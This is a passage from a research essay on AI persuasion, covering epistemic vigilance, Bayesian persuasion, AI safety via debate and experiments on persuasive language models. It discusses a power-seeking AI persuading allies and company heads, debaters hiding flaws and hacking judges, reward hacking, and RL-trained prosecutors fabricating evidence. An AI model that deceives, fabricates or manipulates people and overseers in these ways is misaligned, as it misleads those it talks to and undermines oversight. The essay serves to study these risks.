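The sceptic thinks AI has already reached the first level and would be surprised if anything could exceed 4a. Ordinary persuasion often depends on having something to offer, such as money, status or company, and an AI system has little of this by default. Famous persuaders also benefited from their circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian tsar and tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their son, and less vulnerable people eventually murdered him. Skill at selling seems to have a fairly low ceiling too. Beyond a basic level, success depends mostly on finding the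 right customers and making many attempts.

Even so, a ceiling at 4a would allow a persuader to be as persuasive as anyone in history to millions of people at once. The sceptic doubts that tailoring messages to each person would work much better than tailoring them to about a hundred types of people, but that limits only one of the persuader's advantages. Someone could completely reject the possibility of hypnotic persuasion and still share most of Dai's worry.

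Mercier has a more practical reason for doubting that AI will mislead the public. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that attention is scarce and the internet already holds more articles than anyone could read, so a thousand more would find almost no readers. He added that he knew little about language models, and his argument fits articles better than conversations. Someone chatting with an AI system is already paying attention, and the system can answer each doubt as it comes up. Mercier thinks this kind of exchange changes minds far more than advertising does, because advertisers have no time to argue. The failure of most advertising is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive a long conversation could be.

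### Refusing arguments one cannot answer

A target of persuasion may do better by not trying to judge the argument at all. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019, first published in 2013), Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's elaborate and mistaken books about ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him. So did the rebuttals when he read them, and then the replies to the rebuttals won him back. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that in ancient history, his finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true, and he decided to believe the professors.

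Alexander points out that this is correct by the rules of probability. Suppose one fringe theory in a hundred is true. If the case for a true theory convinces a reader nine times in ten, and the case for a false one convinces her one time in ten, being convinced should raise her estimate that the theory is true from 1% to about 8%. If a skilled persuader can also convince her of false theories nine times in ten, her estimate should stay at 1%.

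A better persuader gives a listener more reason to ignore the argument. She can ignore it without finding its flaw, so this is one of the few safeguards that the persuader can't weaken by hiding the flaw better.

The difficulty is knowing when to refuse. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning, except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks less educated people sensibly refuse any belief that sounds weird. A persuader can get round both rules by asking for something that sounds normal, or by reaching a strange conclusion through a series of ordinary requests. Deferring to experts also gives persuaders a reason to deceive or impersonate those experts.

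Refusal also leads people to reject true arguments. In the example above, a reader who rejects every fringe theory is right 99 times in 100, but she will never discover the true one. What sounds weird also depends on upbringing, and Alexander notes that in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work. He thinks people who never learn to refuse are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but are also the only ones who can notice when something everybody believes is wrong.

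A law student commenting on the essay gave an example where refusing to follow an argument would have served people well. In *Buck v. Bell*, the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, which many educated people at the time defended with sophisticated legal and scientific arguments. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may have had an answer to those arguments, or he may simply have refused to follow them. The student wondered whether he had just been lucky.

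Medicine has found a way to be sceptical of new claims while rejecting fewer true ones. Doctors ignore most exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, but they change their practice after repeated trials and reviews. Doctors eventually accept true claims this way, although patients may wait years to benefit from them.

Refusal also fails against a persuader who wants the target to do nothing. Someone who wants to keep a patient from having a necessary operation only has to make the patient distrust the surgeon. Mercier thinks rejecting true information is already a bigger problem than believing false information, since people who refuse vaccines have nearly always heard the correct information and rejected it.

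### A small advantage over the right people

Cults and frauds show that vigilance fails for some people. Mercier accepts this but thinks these failures owe more to what people want than to the deceiver's skill. Every culture has useless remedies, because sick people want to do something and most illnesses clear up anyway. He adds that people often hold false beliefs without acting on them. Most of those who believed that political aides were abusing children in a pizza restaurant did no more than leave it a one-star review.

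A *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict agrees that writers exaggerate human gullibility but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a group that makes dissenters unwelcome and whose members seem to have abandoned their usual caution. Sperber and colleagues' explanation for such groups is that people look for arguments for their own side and leave others to find the flaws. This works well when the others disagree, but when everyone shares the same view, nobody looks for the flaws, and the members may push one another towards fanaticism.

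If some people are easy to persuade, an AI system may not need to be much more persuasive than a human. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system seeking power could work through human allies, since people such as Lenin and Napoleon gained control of countries without superhuman abilities. Even if they were lucky, the system could back many would-be leaders at once and give more help to the ones who made progress.

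The prison-camp figures show why the number of targets matters. If half a percent of targets really do give in, which Mercier doubts, a persuader who needs one particular person will almost always fail. But if any of a thousand people will do, and they decide independently, he has a better than 99% chance of winning over at least one and can expect to win over about five.

The most worrying targets of persuasion in the essay are the heads of AI companies. They already expect AI to turn out well and are proud of what they have built, so an AI system would be telling them something they want to hear. Persuading one of them could give it access to software that runs almost everywhere and to hundreds of millions of users. The essay also cites people who have damaged their own lives after long conversations with chatbots, though it acknowledges that they are probably more prone to mental illness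 than average. These cases show that some people are vulnerable, but not how common this is, and they reveal little about a wary executive with advisers.

Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One argued that people have been evolving to persuade each other for a very long time, so it may be harder for machines to surpass them at persuasion than at mathematics. Another noted that the cult leader Charles Manson relied on drugs and power games as well as words. A third observed that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an ambitious AI system seem less likely than other people to become attached to one.

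The essay began as a reply to a friend who thought society would resist because people notice new tricks and adapt, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next. Its author answered that revolutions have succeeded anyway. This kind of resistance is stronger against a persuader who has to win over many people for years, because they have time to compare notes and warn each other. It provides much less protection when one executive can make the decision alone in an afternoon.

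## The view that the rules of the exchange decide the outcome

An executive who must decide alone in an afternoon is vulnerable to a clever adviser partly because of the rules she works under. If she knew how the adviser chose what to tell her, or could hear from a second adviser whose job was to prove the first one wrong, the first might do her less harm and perhaps some good. On this view, whether people can withstand a strong persuader depends on what they know about the persuader's methods and on whether someone equally able may reply.

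### A judge who knows the prosecutor's method

Economists have worked out how much a persuader can influence a target who reasons perfectly and knows his methods. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt seems at least 50% likely. With no evidence, she acquits everyone.

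The prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds, but he can choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. Suppose he designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for a share q of innocent ones. The judge knows the design. When the investigation points to guilt, she uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of guilt as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

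If q is zero, she can be certain, and the prosecutor convicts only the 30% who are guilty. Raising q wins him more convictions but makes each finding of guilt less convincing. When q reaches 3/7, her belief in guilt is exactly 50%, which is just enough for her to convict. He stops there because she would acquit everyone if he raised it further. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

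| Judge | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no evidence and acquits everyone | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Has complete evidence | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Believes every report of guilt | 100 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The bottom row adds a naive judge who believes any report of guilt, so a prosecutor who is free to lie can report guilt every time, and she gets 70 verdicts wrong. The judge who knows the prosecutor's method gets 30 wrong, as many as if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone. He deprives her of all the benefit she could have had from the evidence, but he can't leave her worse off than she would be without him.

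Working harder would not help him. A rational judge's estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30% across all defendants, because no investigation can make her more suspicious on average than the facts warrant. If she needs to be 50% sure before convicting, she can be that sure in at most 60% of cases, since 60% of 50% is 30%. The same reasoning sets a limit for any threshold. A judge who had to be 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants, including only about 3 innocent people for every 100 defendants tried.

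Real persuaders often hide unfavourable results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot do. Some real persuaders face similar restrictions. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. But hiding results wouldn't raise the 60% limit against a judge who knew that the prosecutor might do it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would let him do better. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) considers a persuader who privately runs as many experiments as he likes and reveals only the results he chooses. It identifies a condition under which he can do as well as the original prosecutor, even though the target allows for his selectiveness.

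He can do better if the judge is wrong about his method. Suppose she thinks the investigation wrongly implicates 3/7 of innocent defendants, but it implicates all of them. She will convict everyone and get 70 verdicts wrong, just like the naive judge. Over many cases, she could notice that every investigation pointed to guilt when only 60% should. But a single finding of guilt looks the same under either method, so someone making one important decision has no such record to check.

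The judge also needs to know what might be true and how likely each possibility is. In a LessWrong thread on Bayesian persuasion, this seemed manageable for a narrow question, such as how much Apple's stock will rise next week, but listing every possible state of the world seemed practically impossible in most cases.

### Choosing the story after the facts

A persuader may not need to control the evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who offers only an interpretation of facts the target already knows. The target accepts this interpretation if it makes the facts less surprising than her own does.

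In the paper's main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the entrepreneur's chance of success has stayed the same, the investor's estimate for the next company should be 57%. A persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the estimate to 80%.

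Even if the chance of success never changed, the persuader's story that it did fits the record better. The probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7% if the chance of success stayed the same, and 8.3% if it changed when he says it did. A standard statistical comparison therefore favours the false story by five to one.

The investor in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model ignores the fact that the persuader chose the story after seeing the record. The persuader would have told a different story if the record had been different, so a good fit is much weaker evidence than it looks. Because the investor doesn't correct for this, the persuader can leave the investor worse off on average. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model can't do that to the judge, because she corrects for his choices.

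There is still a limit on what a listener will believe. Pat thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and he will invest in one if he is at least 50% sure it is good. He believes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time, so when he learns that a fund had high returns last year, he thinks it is 43% likely to be good. If a broker tells him that only good funds have high returns, Pat will reject the claim, because it makes last year's result at most 20% likely, compared with 35% under his own view. The broker can persuade him with the weaker claim that all good funds and about 19% of bad ones have high returns. This fits the result as well as Pat's own view does and raises his belief that the fund is good to 57%, so he invests.

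The broker can raise Pat's belief to at most about 57%, which is Pat's original belief (20%) divided by the probability that his own view gave to the facts (35%). If Pat had thought high returns only 20% likely, the broker could have made him certain. People are therefore easiest to mislead when they can't explain what they have seen. More evidence may not help, because a long, messy record is often harder to explain than a short one.

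Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the same reasoning to Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great*. Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had performed exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what set them apart. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that his claim that the companies had "made the leap" explained their returns eight times better than the assumption that their average return had never changed. In the nearly 20 years after the book came out, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included, the leap explained the returns less well than no change did. Waiting for the later returns would have given readers a better test of Collins's claim, but the book was still among the five best-selling business books in 2016–17.

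It also matters whether the persuader has to tell everyone the same story. The broker may also want to persuade Oscar, who thinks the fund is 40% likely to be good but that past returns reveal nothing. He can persuade Pat and Oscar separately in private. If he has to use one story for both, he can't persuade both, because the strongest story that Oscar will accept leaves Pat only 38% sure. A persuader who talks to each target separately, as a chatbot does, avoids this problem.

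In theory, an opponent is a weaker remedy for misleading stories than one might expect. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in later work that rival lawyers who control the evidence end up revealing all of it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that rivals who only interpret the evidence tend to cancel each other out. If one persuader praises the entrepreneur, another criticises her, and the investor will consider any story, the investor ends up back at 50%, her estimate before she saw the record. A jury in the same position isn't misled, but it gives the verdict it would have given without the disputed evidence.

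An opponent who always gives the accurate account does even worse, because a persuader with enough freedom to invent stories can then raise the investor's estimate to 99%. An opponent who wants her to reach the correct estimate, but will use whichever story fits best, can keep her estimate down to 76%. The accurate account is less persuasive because it attributes part of the past to chance, and people prefer explanations that make the past look inevitable.

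These results depend on targets who can't think of their own stories and who don't discount stories from interested parties. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider targets who require a story to fit the evidence better when the persuader has a motive to mislead. These targets respond less to all evidence, including good evidence, and a persuader can still sometimes mislead them.

### Debate as a safeguard

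*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving every AI persuader an equally capable opponent. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which has won. Training rewards each system only for winning, so neither gains anything by leaving the other's false claims unchallenged.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose a long argument rests on two claims, each of those rests on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million claims, far too many for a judge to read. But an opponent who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it in 20 steps by picking the faulty claim at each level. In theory, this lets a person correctly judge arguments that are much too long to read, provided the debaters have unlimited computing power.

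If lies are easier to refute, more optimisation pressure should help the judge, because a better liar would also face a better critic. Several experiments have tested this using short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. As the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, the debaters have read the story but the judge has not. The judge chooses between two answers to a question about the story, and the debaters can show quotations that software has checked against the text. Researchers compare this with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues unopposed, for the right answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half.

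Early trials with only one or two rounds of argument did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested longer debates between people and let the judges ask questions. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Compared with less skilled AI models, people made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. The sources of the judges' errors may explain this difference. In the human debates, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a better debater would avoid. In the human consultancies, 52% came from the expert hiding relevant evidence, which a better persuader would do more effectively.

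Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the effect of optimisation more directly. Two copies of a language model debated, one defending the correct answer and the other a convincing wrong one. The researchers optimised the debaters only for persuasiveness, partly through best-of-n search, in which another model picked the most convincing argument.

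| Judge | Correct without the story or a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 76% |

The clearest evidence against the idea that harder optimisation always makes people judge worse comes from an experiment in which two debaters argued over questions about a story. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But the setup made the right answer considerably easier to identify. One debater always defended it, neither could invent a quotation, and a few lines from the story could often settle the question. Even with this help, people chose the wrong answer 12% of the time.

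Khan's team improved the debaters by selecting their messages. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, instead trained models to win. An earlier project had tried this without significantly improving accuracy, but here a model acting as judge did become more accurate. Training a persuader to win without an opponent did not improve the judge's accuracy.

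### Arguments whose flaw nobody could find

Harder questions had already caused more trouble. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people about tricky physics problems, which a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. One question was whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One expert honestly defended the right answer, and another tried to make the judge accept a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

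Ordinary discussion did not work reliably, even with very intelligent judges who spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. In a debate about a melting iceberg, one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and responded with a question. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down misleadingly, then made only true statements within that framework.

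The team responded by changing the rules, and Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, list the main changes.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Debaters state specific claims, and each new round covers only one dispute |
| Using true claims to suggest something false | The opponent can make the next round about whether the claims support the answer |
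| Making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater made at the time of the statement |
| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays part of their score to choose the next topic |

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate explained a vague statement differently from the debater, the opponent could show the judge the contradiction.

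The dishonest debaters then found a tactic that the new rules could not stop, which was to build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false conclusion, F. He chooses a statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. One of these claims must be wrong, but neither he nor his opponent knows which.

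He can then defend each claim with two more in the same way, which gives four claims with one error among them, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. His opponent knows that the conclusion is false but would have to be very lucky to pick the false claim. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is right, and has to decide whether to trust the rest. The honest arguments were also long. In one example, less than half of the argument contained about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater.

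As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they studied. But they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors, so the claim that nobody could find them is based on the efforts of a small group. One reader suggested that the honest debater simply argue that the approach looked suspicious. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert may be suspicious only because she has solved many similar problems and can feel that this approach will become messy, which is hard to prove to someone without her experience.

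Another reader doubted that most bad arguments in real life work this way, because people with opposing worldviews usually reject each other's starting assumptions and can explain away each other's objections. If so, debate has a different problem, because the two sides may never reach a small claim that a judge can settle.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can help a judge check some arguments she could not understand alone, but only if a random search would have a reasonable chance of finding an error. This condition excludes many long arguments in which one mistake is fatal. The 2023 debates about short stories did not seriously test this problem, and Michael's team left it to later work on harder questions.

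### Making a debater commit to where the error is

Theorists have since looked for rules that don't require the honest debater to find a hidden flaw. In the original theory, the computing power the honest debater needs might grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed rules under which it grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest debater has exponentially more computing power.

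*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with hidden flaws by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, divides her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from that claim.

The earlier example with A and F shows why this helps. Bob doesn't know which of the two claims is false, so he can honestly say that each is 50% likely. Alice must now say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. But she chose A because she didn't know whether it was true, so she can't reliably beat his estimates.

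However, honest provers can also lose this way. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,000 separate claims, all of them correct. If Bob says that each is 99.9% likely, his estimates imply only a 37% chance that they are all true, and Alice may be unable to prove that any one estimate is slightly too low. The method therefore works well only if true conclusions have "stable" arguments, which still hold when the estimates change a little. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat false arguments, but the judge may reject true ones too. Alexander's readers also risk rejecting true arguments when they refuse to believe arguments they cannot answer.

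These are mathematical results about idealised debaters, and applying them in practice requires further assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), written by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, sets out an argument that developers might use to show that an AI system doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage it. The argument requires that the system becomes good at debate, that winning debates makes it mostly honest, and that it stays honest in use. The company must also be able to tolerate some errors, which rules out decisions where one mistake would be disastrous.

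### Newer trials with people and machines

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and language models judged disputed factual claims rather than questions about a hidden story. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy for every type of judge, but even with an opponent arguing the other side, people were right only 70.1% of the time. That figure is lower than in Khan's experiment, but the questions and the kind of judge were different, so it doesn't show that debate has become less effective.

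The same experiment gave some language-model judges human-like personas and told some of the debaters what those personas were. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Knowing the judge's views made little difference to accuracy when both sides could use the information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's broker, by contrast, gains from tailoring his stories partly because nobody else is talking to his clients.

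*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) again found that debate helped human judges. These judges improved more than the people in the 2025 trial, but they started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve. The language models did not benefit from debate. Those without personas were still more accurate than the people at the end, probably because they already knew some of the answers. Combining several judges' votes worked best when more confident judges' votes were given more weight. Adding different AI models to a group of people discussing the debate did not significantly improve the people's accuracy.

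The judge's ability relative to the debaters seems to matter a great deal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges with a minimum level of ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found such a threshold among language models working on code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy when the judge was above that threshold, as when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged debates between copies of the newer Opus 4.6. Earlier work discussed in the 2026 human trial found that debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

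This limits what Khan's result can show about much stronger persuaders. His debaters became more persuasive, but they were 2023 models arguing about short stories that the judges could easily have understood. If AI systems keep improving while human judges stay the same, the judges could fall below the threshold on some questions, where they might be unable to tell which debater had refuted the other, even if one had.

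Training debaters for longer puts more pressure on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained models on mathematics problems, using another model's verdicts as the reward. When they trained a model without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training through debate reduced this problem. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) reports that debate training made the models' proposed answers more accurate, but that the models also learned to exploit the judge. Only the debaters learn in this kind of training, so the judge cannot adapt to their tricks.

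## How far persuasion grows with the effort put into it

A debater can practise on an AI judge thousands of times. People are slower and more expensive to practise on, and they can get tired or suspicious. Most experiments with human targets therefore compare persuaders that differ in size, training, instructions or preparation, and measure how much more the better-equipped ones change opinions.

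### Larger models

In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 short messages from 24 language models on ten US policy issues in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points towards its position. Each tenfold increase in a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) was associated with a further shift of about 2.9 points.

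Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mostly because some small models wrote incoherently or wandered off the subject. Once the researchers allowed for this, larger models had no significant advantage. The best models of the time already wrote clearly and kept to the subject, so extra size could not help them in this way. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion parameters each, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion.

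Nobody had trained these models to persuade, and a written message cannot answer a reader's doubts. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to the shift.

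Growth of this kind slows quickly, because each extra point requires about four times as much computing power. At that rate, ten more points would require about two million times as much. The trend may not continue that far, but even if persuasiveness rose much faster with size, it would still take a lot of computing power to increase it this way.

Companies can make a model more persuasive by changing how they refine it after its main training than by using 100 times as much computing power, which the trend predicts would add 3.2 points. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size.

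### More from the same model

The 2025 experiments also measured several cheaper kinds of effort, again with people as the targets.

| Kind of effort | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Reward model choosing among replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing among replies, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Imitating about 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.3 (may be chance) |
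| Information about the target | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

Using a reward model to choose the best of at least 12 replies raised a small open-source model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained less, perhaps because their replies to the same message are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference.

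Drafting more replies would probably increase persuasion, but each extra reply would add less. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them equally well across the whole curve, the best of 1,000 would add about 4.6 points instead of 2.3, and the best of a million about 6.9. The gains would be larger if extremely persuasive replies were more common than the curve predicts, and smaller if the reward model misjudged unusual replies.

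*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a marketing system that had the second problem. The system repeatedly rewrote a promotional email to score better with a reward model, and the researchers checked the results with a second reward model trained on separate data. After one round of rewriting, the second model's scores implied that a typical new email would beat a typical original about 59% of the time. After three rounds this fell to 54%, while the first model's figure barely changed, from 58% to 57%. These figures are predicted preferences and don't show how recipients actually responded.

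Training models to imitate persuasive arguments has given mixed results. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments. In an experiment with 835 Americans, the second stage increased attitude change by 0.3 standard deviations compared with the first stage alone. A third stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, but it reused the second stage's arguments, so the model received little new feedback. The researchers had not registered their plan in advance. They also found that GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the other experiments.

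Information about the target made the models only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. The models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some tests their age, education and politics, but no method of tailoring added more than one point. A persuader with someone's entire message history would know far more, so the result is mainly evidence against large gains from simple tailoring.

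Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to begin by drawing out their views, worked less well than the basic instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who initially disagreed with the model, the best combinations moved opinions by 26.5 points.

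### More claims and more errors

The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and many of the extra claims were wrong. The table shows the share of claims that the fact-checking system rated accurate for two of the most persuasive models.

| Model | With other instructions | When told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, first test | 70% | 56% |
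| GPT-4.5, second test | 82% | 72% |

The reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points in the open-source models. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

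The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model producing as many facts as possible runs out of accurate ones.

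People may still believe the false claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. In Mercier's account, vigilance relies on listeners comparing what they hear with what they already know, which gives them little protection against a false statistic about a subject they know nothing about.

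### Human skill and typing speed

The same experiments compared AI with increasingly skilled and well-prepared human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with human targets. The best performers among ordinary members of the public received £10, while the other human persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
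| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than the elite debaters. The coaching tool then let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It also showed them how far each conversation had shifted the other person's view. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which may have been chance, and AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

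The researchers then restricted the AI to replies of roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the restriction, its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because length, speed and the number of claims all changed together, it is unclear which mattered most. But the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group of human persuaders was.

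AI moved people by 13 or 14 points in text conversations, so the apparent limit of about ten points in the human results came at least partly from how fast people can type. This weakens the argument that persuasion must have a low limit because the best human persuaders are only a little better than average.

Reading speed may set the next limit. The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which would take about eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. When it made a third as many claims, it was about four points less persuasive. Tripling the number of claims to about 110 could make it another four points more persuasive, but the target might then have to read for 24 minutes. Many unpaid readers would give up before then.

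Most of the effect also faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign might keep opinions from drifting back by talking to people repeatedly, but these experiments did not test that. Fading matters less when a decision cannot be reversed, because the effect has to last only until the target acts.

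AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to act. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a conversation about something else, while the canvassers, whose firm had spent years fundraising for the charity, raised it by 6.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave.

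In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to get people to choose sponsored products. It succeeded about 61% of the time when it could persuade openly, but only 41% when it was instructed to hide what it was doing. In this case, at least, having to avoid suspicion made the chatbot less persuasive. The people it persuaded valued their choices at least as much as people who chose without active persuasion valued theirs, so it is unclear how many had made a mistake.

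### Training against a simulated target

Researchers have applied much more pressure to AI models that play the target. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used a courtroom game based on real trials at London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model, playing a juror, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor could use only listed evidence, so anything else it presented as evidence counted as a fabrication.

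After each turn, the juror gave its probability of convicting, which started at 0.1 for a "stubborn" juror. The prosecutor was trained with reinforcement learning to raise that number. After 100 training steps, the average increase had gone from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one, close to the maximum possible increase of 0.9. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six.

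Nobody had told the prosecutors to invent evidence. Logical arguments also tended to raise the juror's number, but the reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor had raised it honestly. The prosecutors also invented more claims in two games they had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice.

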